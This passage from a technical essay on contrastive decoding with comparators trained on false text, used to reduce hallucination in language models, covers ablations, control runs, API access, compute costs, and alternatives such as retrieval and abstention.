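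Results from HIO, the image method with a trained comparator, offer some indirect support. Only 41.4% of its captions contained invented objects, while none of the untrained methods that Bendre and colleagues tested on LLaVA got below greedy decoding's 50.0%. The two experiments may differ in their images and settings, but HIO's gain of 8.6 points is larger than any gain from the cutoff on LLaVA.

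RCD's ablation comes closest to a noise control for a trained text comparator. Sheng and colleagues replaced the worst-case shifts in the comparator's training inputs with random shifts, or removed them. The table gives the change from greedy decoding, in points.

| Shift during training | TruthfulQA MC1 | FACTOR Wiki | FACTOR Expert | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.7 | −18.0 | −10.6 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
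| None | +8.7 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| Worst-case (RCD) | +12.4 | +2.2 | +12.7 | +4.7 | +3.1 |

The first row differs from the others, so comparators trained on false text don't all work equally well. The comparator's predictions clearly affect the first three scores. But random shifts may have produced a badly trained model, and the harm from a bad comparator doesn't establish that a good one helps because its predictions distinguish false statements from true ones.

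The results in the last two columns suggest the opposite. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the model writes its own answers, the comparator that lowered FACTOR scores so much gave the same gain as the others. At least 90% of RCD's improvement on these tests therefore doesn't depend on how well its comparator was trained. The improvement may come from the subtraction making answers shorter, which helps on tests that require an exact match, but the paper doesn't report the answers' length.

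Sheng and colleagues' random shifts affect only the comparator's training. No published experiment on ICD, RCD or CDT replaces the comparator's predictions with noise, or keeps the cutoff and removes everything else. *CONCOR* and the looped-model experiments are the best available replies to the critics, but neither tests factual statements in text. Trained comparators plausibly do better than VCD, but the evidence so far doesn't establish how much of their gain comes from having learned falsehoods.

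### A control protocol

A developer can test whether the comparison causes the gain with a few extra runs, each keeping only part of the full method. If a run matches the full method's score, the part left out wasn't needed.

| Control run | What it keeps | What it would show if it matched the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, target alone | Only the target's first choice | The method only makes sampling less random |
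| Cutoff only, β and γ at zero | The same cutoff and sampling | Removing unlikely words is enough |
| Matched temperature, with the cutoff | The same average sharpness | The comparator acts as a temperature setting |
| Shuffled adjustments | Adjustments of the same size, on random tokens | It doesn't matter which words the comparator favours |
| Comparator trained on unrelated text | The base model, adapter and amount of training | The gain comes from the lack of assistant training or from fine-tuning itself |
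| Comparator trained on true answers to the same questions | The same topics, length and style | The gain comes from format, not falsehood |

The first three runs need no comparator and should be done before the others. Comparing against greedy decoding is essential even if the finished system will sample, because the image methods looked effective mainly when researchers compared them with plain sampling.

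The net exponent isn't enough to choose the matched temperature, because a comparator with flat predictions sharpens the target's predictions even when the net exponent is 1, as in the 60% and 40% example above. It's better to measure the average entropy of the full method's next-token probabilities, then lower the target's temperature until its average entropy on the same texts is equal.

Each token needs its own noise value because the softmax cancels any value added equally to all of them. Shuffling the real adjustments is safer than drawing Gaussian noise because it preserves their exact sizes, including any extreme ones. At each step, the program computes the adjustment for every token that passes the cutoff, then randomly reassigns these values among the same tokens.

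In the Pennsylvania example, the (1 + α), −α rule with α = 1 puts Harrisburg first by multiplying the target's probabilities by 0.71 for Philadelphia, 4 for Harrisburg and 0.45 for Pittsburgh. These three multipliers can be assigned to the cities in six ways, and Harrisburg comes first in only two. If a method scored no better over hundreds of questions than it did with its multipliers shuffled like this, its comparator would be contributing nothing specific. For multiple-choice tests, which have no cutoff, the developer can shuffle the comparator's total scores among the answers to each question.

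The two retrained comparators are the most important controls for ICD and CDT, and they require the most compute. Both should start from the same base model as the hallucinatory comparator and train for the same number of steps with the same adapter. The comparator trained on true answers is the stricter test if the true and false answers match in length and phrasing. If subtracting it improves factuality as much as subtracting the hallucinatory comparator does, the gain doesn't come from the false content of the training data. Training on true answers could also make this comparator more accurate, so the developer should check how often it prefers the target model's actual mistakes.

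Reversing the contrast, so that the comparator's preferences are added instead of subtracted, takes little extra work. If the comparator favours false statements, this should lower factuality. A score over several hundred answers would be far more convincing than one invented biography. The test can't replace the other controls, because adding almost any weak model's preferences will make a good model worse.

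Every control should get as much tuning as the full method, or the full method may win only because the developer tried more settings for it. Detecting a small difference between runs also takes many questions. Suppose that on 200 of 1,000 questions, exactly one of the full method and a control is right. If the two are equally good, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A one-point lead over the shuffled run could then easily be chance, but a five-point lead would be good evidence that the comparator's choice of words matters.

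## Deciding whether to deploy comparators

A developer can discover most reasons not to use a comparator before training one. It takes an afternoon to test whether the target model contains enough knowledge for reordering its predictions to help, and the developer can usually check the documentation to see whether the provider exposes the model's probabilities. The costs, the alternatives and the risk of misuse matter only for systems that pass these two checks.

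### Does the model hold the right answer?

A comparator reorders continuations that the target already finds plausible. In the words of Yang and colleagues, CDT "cannot create new knowledge out of thin air". Repeated sampling gives a rough idea of how many errors are within its reach:

1. Collect a few hundred questions like those users will ask, with known answers.
2. Sample 50 answers to each from the target at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p filtering.
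3. Have a second model match each answer to the reference.
4. Compare how often the right answer appears with how often the most common wrong one does.

Suppose 500 questions give the following result.

| What the samples contain | Questions | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is the most common | 300 | Nothing needed, and a comparator may do harm |
| The right answer appears, but a wrong one is more common | 60 | A comparator, or reasoning before answering |
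| The right answer never appears | 140 | Retrieval, a more knowledgeable model, or declining to answer |

Here a comparator could raise accuracy by at most about 12 points. If it corrected the answers to half of the 60 questions but introduced errors in 5% of the 300, the net gain would be 15 questions, or 3 points. Retrieval could in principle help with all 200 questions the model tends to get wrong.

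Fifty samples will miss some rare answers. An answer with a probability of 2% has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples and a 98% chance in 200. But even if that answer is correct, finding it may not help much. If the leading wrong answer has a probability of 80%, the correct one is a fortieth as likely, and a plausibility cutoff of δ = 0.1 would normally remove it at the token where the two diverge.

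The right answer can also turn up by luck. A model that guesses evenly among 30 plausible years has about an 82% chance of giving the right one at least once in 50 samples. The developer should therefore count a fact as known only if the right answer appears clearly more often than most wrong answers of the same kind.

Agreement between the samples can't replace the reference answers because, as Huang points out, a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently. If the target can reason before it answers, the developer should run the test both ways, since Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many stored facts that models can't recall directly. Questions that the target answers correctly once it reasons don't need a comparator.

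### Does the interface expose enough?

At every step, the decoding loop needs the target model's probabilities for every token that might pass the cutoff. Some leading commercial models no longer provide any. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p. The November entry for GPT-6.2 lists no change to these restrictions.

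Earlier OpenAI models gave partial access to log-probabilities. Reasoning models don't support them, according to an error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. But in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra doesn't have the "none" setting.

Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the matching response field empty. The route also ignores "logit_bias", which would otherwise let a program raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that Google's equivalent route for Gemini rejected a request for log-probabilities in 2025. That report covers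 only the compatible route, so anyone planning to use Gemini would need to check Google's own interface.

A short list of probabilities would often be enough. Where OpenAI's interface does return them, it gives at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Let p be the probability of the leading token. With δ = 0.1, every other eligible token has a probability of at least 0.1p, and together they have at most 1 − p, so their number can't exceed

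(1 − p) / 0.1p

This is below 20 whenever p is more than a third, so the list of 20 then contains every token that passes the cutoff. When the model is less certain, the list may leave out some of these tokens.

Comparators are hard to build for a closed model because ICD and CDT train theirs from the target's base version, which outsiders don't have. An unrelated open model probably splits text into different tokens, so its token probabilities couldn't be compared directly with the target's. Zhang and colleagues leave models whose token probabilities are unavailable for future work.

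With open weights, the developer can run the decoding loop directly. Libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers let a program change the logits before each token is chosen. Serving engines such as vLLM can apply different adapters to different requests, but combining the predictions of several requests at every step usually takes custom code. The developer still needs to check that the models' vocabularies match, even within a family. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000, so a comparator built for one can't be used with the other.

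### How much time and memory does it take?

Zhang and colleagues give two accounts of ICD's speed. They write in their analysis that the method causes no slowdown because the target and the comparator run at the same time, but in their limitations section they report latency about 1.6 times as high because each token needs two forward passes. A forward pass is one run of a network to get the next-token probabilities.

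If one processor runs both models in turn, their times add up. If each model has its own processor, the program waits only for the slower one and then combines two lists of numbers, which takes very little time. But the second arrangement still does all the extra computation and uses hardware that could have served other users.

Sheng and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a single graphics processor. Greedy decoding took 138 seconds, ICD 402 seconds (2.9 times as long) and RCD 385 seconds (2.8 times). Two passes through models of equal size should take about twice as long as one, so either their program had other overheads or the methods wrote longer answers. ICD and RCD do the same work at each step and differ only in how the comparator was trained, so RCD's slightly shorter time, which Sheng and colleagues count in its favour, is more likely to be noise or a difference in answer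 length.

Yang and colleagues expect CDT to take only slightly more time, which they attribute to running "forward propagation twice", but they give no measurement. Their rule needs three sets of probabilities. Two passes would be enough if the comparators, which share base weights, ran as a batch of two with separate adapters. The paper doesn't describe this, so a developer should plan for three passes until a test shows otherwise.

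Zhang and colleagues call the extra memory negligible because the comparator is only an adapter, which is true if the adapter sits on the target's own weights. But ICD and CDT attach their adapters to the base model while the target is the chat model, so both full sets of weights have to be in memory. CDT's ablation suggests that moving the adapters to the chat model would reduce accuracy only slightly. A 7B system could then run on a single copy of the weights, but Yang and colleagues didn't report a test with both comparators moved.

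#### A 70B target with two 7B comparators

For a large target, the weights of small comparators matter less than their caches. A model stores numbers called keys and values for every token of the text so that it doesn't have to process the text again at each step. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × 2

where the first 2 counts the keys and the values. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which gives 0.33 megabytes per token. Llama-2-7B has only 32 layers but 32 of these heads, which gives 0.52 megabytes. Each small comparator therefore needs more cache than the target.

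A model spends most of its generation time reading weights and caches from memory, so the amount of data it reads at each step gives a fair estimate of how long the step takes. The table assumes texts of 4,096 tokens, 16-bit weights, and comparators that share one copy of the base model and run together.

| | Target alone | Added by comparators | Total compared with target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
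| Weights | 140 GB | 14 GB | 1.1 times |
| Cache, one text | 1.3 GB | 4.3 GB | 4.2 times |
| Data read per step, one text | 141 GB | 18 GB | 1.1 times |
| Cache, 32 texts at once | 43 GB | 137 GB | 4.2 times |
| Data read per step, 32 texts at once | 183 GB | 151 GB | 1.8 times |

For a single user, the comparators add about 13% to generation time if they run after the target model, and almost nothing if they run alongside it on their own processor. With 32 users the increase is about 80%, because the texts share the weights but each needs its own caches. Separate copies of the base model would add another 14 gigabytes. Newer small models need smaller caches. Llama-3-8B, for instance, has 8 key-value heads per layer and needs a quarter of the cache that Llama-2-7B does.

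The relative overhead is much higher for a 7B target. Two comparators of the same size would triple decoding time if all three models ran in turn, or double it if the comparators ran as a batch. Zhang and colleagues suggest using smaller comparators, or training only an extra output layer on the target to produce the hallucinations.

Another option is speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts several tokens and the target model checks them all in one pass. Wang and colleagues mention a version for contrastive decoding in which the small model can be both drafter and comparator. In CDT, the truthful comparator would probably be the better drafter, because the decoding rule would often reject names and dates drafted by the hallucinatory one.

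### Would something else work better?

The main experiments on ICD, RCD and CDT compare them with other decoding methods and with methods that change the model's internal states. Those on ICD and CDT also include comparisons with further training. None of these experiments includes a system that looks facts up, checks its draft or declines to answer when unsure.

The comparison with training is the most direct, because Yang and colleagues trained the target on the same data as the comparators. On TruthfulQA, CDT did much better than either kind of training. The table gives factual consistency scores on three other tasks. It also covers inference-time intervention, which shifts the target's internal states in directions associated with truth and needs no second model to generate text.

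| Method | Summaries (FactKB) | Dialogue (DAE) | General instructions (DAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 38.79 | 40.19 | 50.62 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 41.85 | 39.76 | 50.11 |
| Training to prefer true answers to false ones | 43.66 | 41.05 | 51.53 |
| Inference-time intervention | 57.94 | 42.46 | 52.29 |
| CDT | 73.66 | 47.39 | 56.50 |

CDT scores highest on every task, but Yang and colleagues chose its decoding settings separately for each task and don't say how thoroughly they tuned the training. The fine-tuned model is also a weak baseline, because later work found ways to prevent much of the damage that fine-tuning on true text can do. Inference-time intervention gives more than half of CDT's gain on summaries with a fraction of the compute at inference, but it gives no gain on TruthfulQA.

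#### Retrieval

For facts the model never learned, retrieval is the obvious choice. Huang reports that adding FreshPrompt, which puts search results into the prompt, to GPT-4 raised strict accuracy by 47.0 points on a test that includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. Strict accuracy requires every statement in the answer to be correct. When only the main answer had to be correct, the gain was 31.4 points. Increasing the number of search results from one to five raised strict accuracy by 9.2 points, and increasing it from ten to fifteen added 2.0.

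That experiment dates from 2023 and provides little evidence about questions that involve a popular myth, so one can't compare its 47 points with CDT's 13 on TruthfulQA. It does show how much a system can gain when the model doesn't contain the answer. But retrieved pages may be out of date or wrong.

The two approaches can also work together. Zhang and colleagues propose, but didn't test, using the model with retrieved documents as the target and subtracting a hallucinatory comparator. The documents would supply the missing facts, and the comparator would lower the scores of any habitual errors that remain.

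#### Checking after writing

A system can also write its answer normally and then look for evidence on each claim. This method needs only the finished text, so it works with closed models. It can also correct a wrong name and everything that follows from it, whereas a comparator works one token at a time and can't change earlier tokens.

The editor may change more than the errors. Huang compares two editors that received the same retrieved evidence. On drafts answering Natural Questions, EFEC raised the score for how well the evidence supported the text by 12.9 points, but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR, which makes smaller changes, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%. A check without outside evidence is weaker. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers separate questions about its own draft using the same memory that produced the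 errors.

#### Declining to answer

Whether to answer at all depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. Answering pays only if the probability of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct. A comparator that raises this probability from 40% to 60% makes the model more accurate, but the system should still decline to answer.

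Some decoding methods include this choice. Contrastive decoding with abstention, which Huang describes, runs the model with three prompts: one for answering from memory, one with a document, and one for declining. It then averages their logits:

logit = w₁ × memory + w₂ × document + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × declining

The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how confident the model is with each source. If it is confident with neither, most of the weight goes to declining to answer. Like a comparator, this method needs the logits and several passes, and it will not stop a myth that the model is confident in.

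For long answers, conformal factuality removes individual claims instead of the whole answer. It scores each claim's uncertainty and uses examples with known answers to set the threshold for removing claims. Its guarantee holds on average over questions like those examples, not for every answer. The method may also remove true claims along with false ones.

### How well does the evidence fit current models?

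The trained comparators have been tested mostly on models from 2023. ICD's main tests used Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, along with Baichuan2-7B and Mistral-7B. Sheng and colleagues tested RCD only on the Llama-2 family and acknowledge that its effect on other models remains an open question. Yang and colleagues applied CDT to eight models, six of them from the Llama families, and report an average improvement of 14.25% on TruthfulQA for those six. Their ablations and tests on other tasks all used Llama-2-7B-Chat.

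Chen and colleagues' rerun of ICD extends this slightly, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Untrained comparators have been tested on newer Qwen3 models, by Lee and colleagues for answering questions about documents and by Tang and colleagues for solving competition mathematics. Neither experiment shows whether subtracting a model trained on falsehoods would correct a current model's mistakes about the world.

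Current models also fail differently. AA-Omniscience, made by the company Artificial Analysis, is a test of difficult factual questions in several fields. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that leading models scored only slightly above zero. According to the company, the best score had risen to 44 by September 2026. The company then removed the questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

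Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of these questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means that about 12% of its answers are wrong. The remaining 9% are partial answers or refusals. The test defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct:

12 / (12 + 9) = 57%

Even the model that has the most knowledge gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, in more than half of the cases where it doesn't give the right one. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this rate is only 4%, one of the two lowest. LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest rate, 8%, with just 1.7 billion parameters, so a model can get a low rate by declining often as well as by having more knowledge.

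Given these figures, a developer who can use a closed model may gain more by switching to one of these than by adding comparators to an older open model. The figures also matter where many of the remaining errors are guesses about facts the model lacks, because teaching it to decline to answer will prevent more errors than reordering its guesses.

Comparators are also harder to apply to reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before the answer. HaluEval's false answers contain no such reasoning, so a comparator trained on them would be rating text unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. Applying the comparator only to the final answer would avoid most of that problem and much of the extra computation. But by then the target has often settled on a name or a date in its reasoning, and it may give that choice so much probability that the cutoff leaves no alternative. A developer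 should test both approaches on the actual target before relying on either.

### What if someone misuses the comparator?

Sheng and colleagues warn that people could use a hallucinatory comparator to spread misinformation, and recommend using it only for research in controlled environments. Zhang and colleagues worry that their work could give hints on how to manipulate models into fabricating information.

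The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with deployment, since RCD needs its comparator for every token it generates. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the comparator on an internal server that returns only scores to the decoding program. The comparator file is small enough to copy easily. With CDT's settings, four rank-8 adapters on the attention layers of a 7B model have about 25 million parameters, or 50 megabytes.

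A hallucinatory comparator probably adds little danger to the public. Anyone with an open model and a few thousand false examples can train something similar, and an ordinary model will often write misinformation when asked. Accidents inside the developer's own system seem more likely. A program that loads the comparator's adapter into the target model, or adds the comparator's scores instead of subtracting them, will produce fluent but made-up text, as ICD did when its contrast was reversed.

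Such an error may not trigger any alarm, because the text still looks normal. The developer can guard against it by running a fixed set of factual questions after every update and blocking the release if accuracy falls below what the target model achieves without the comparator. If the comparator's server fails, the program should use the target's own probabilities.
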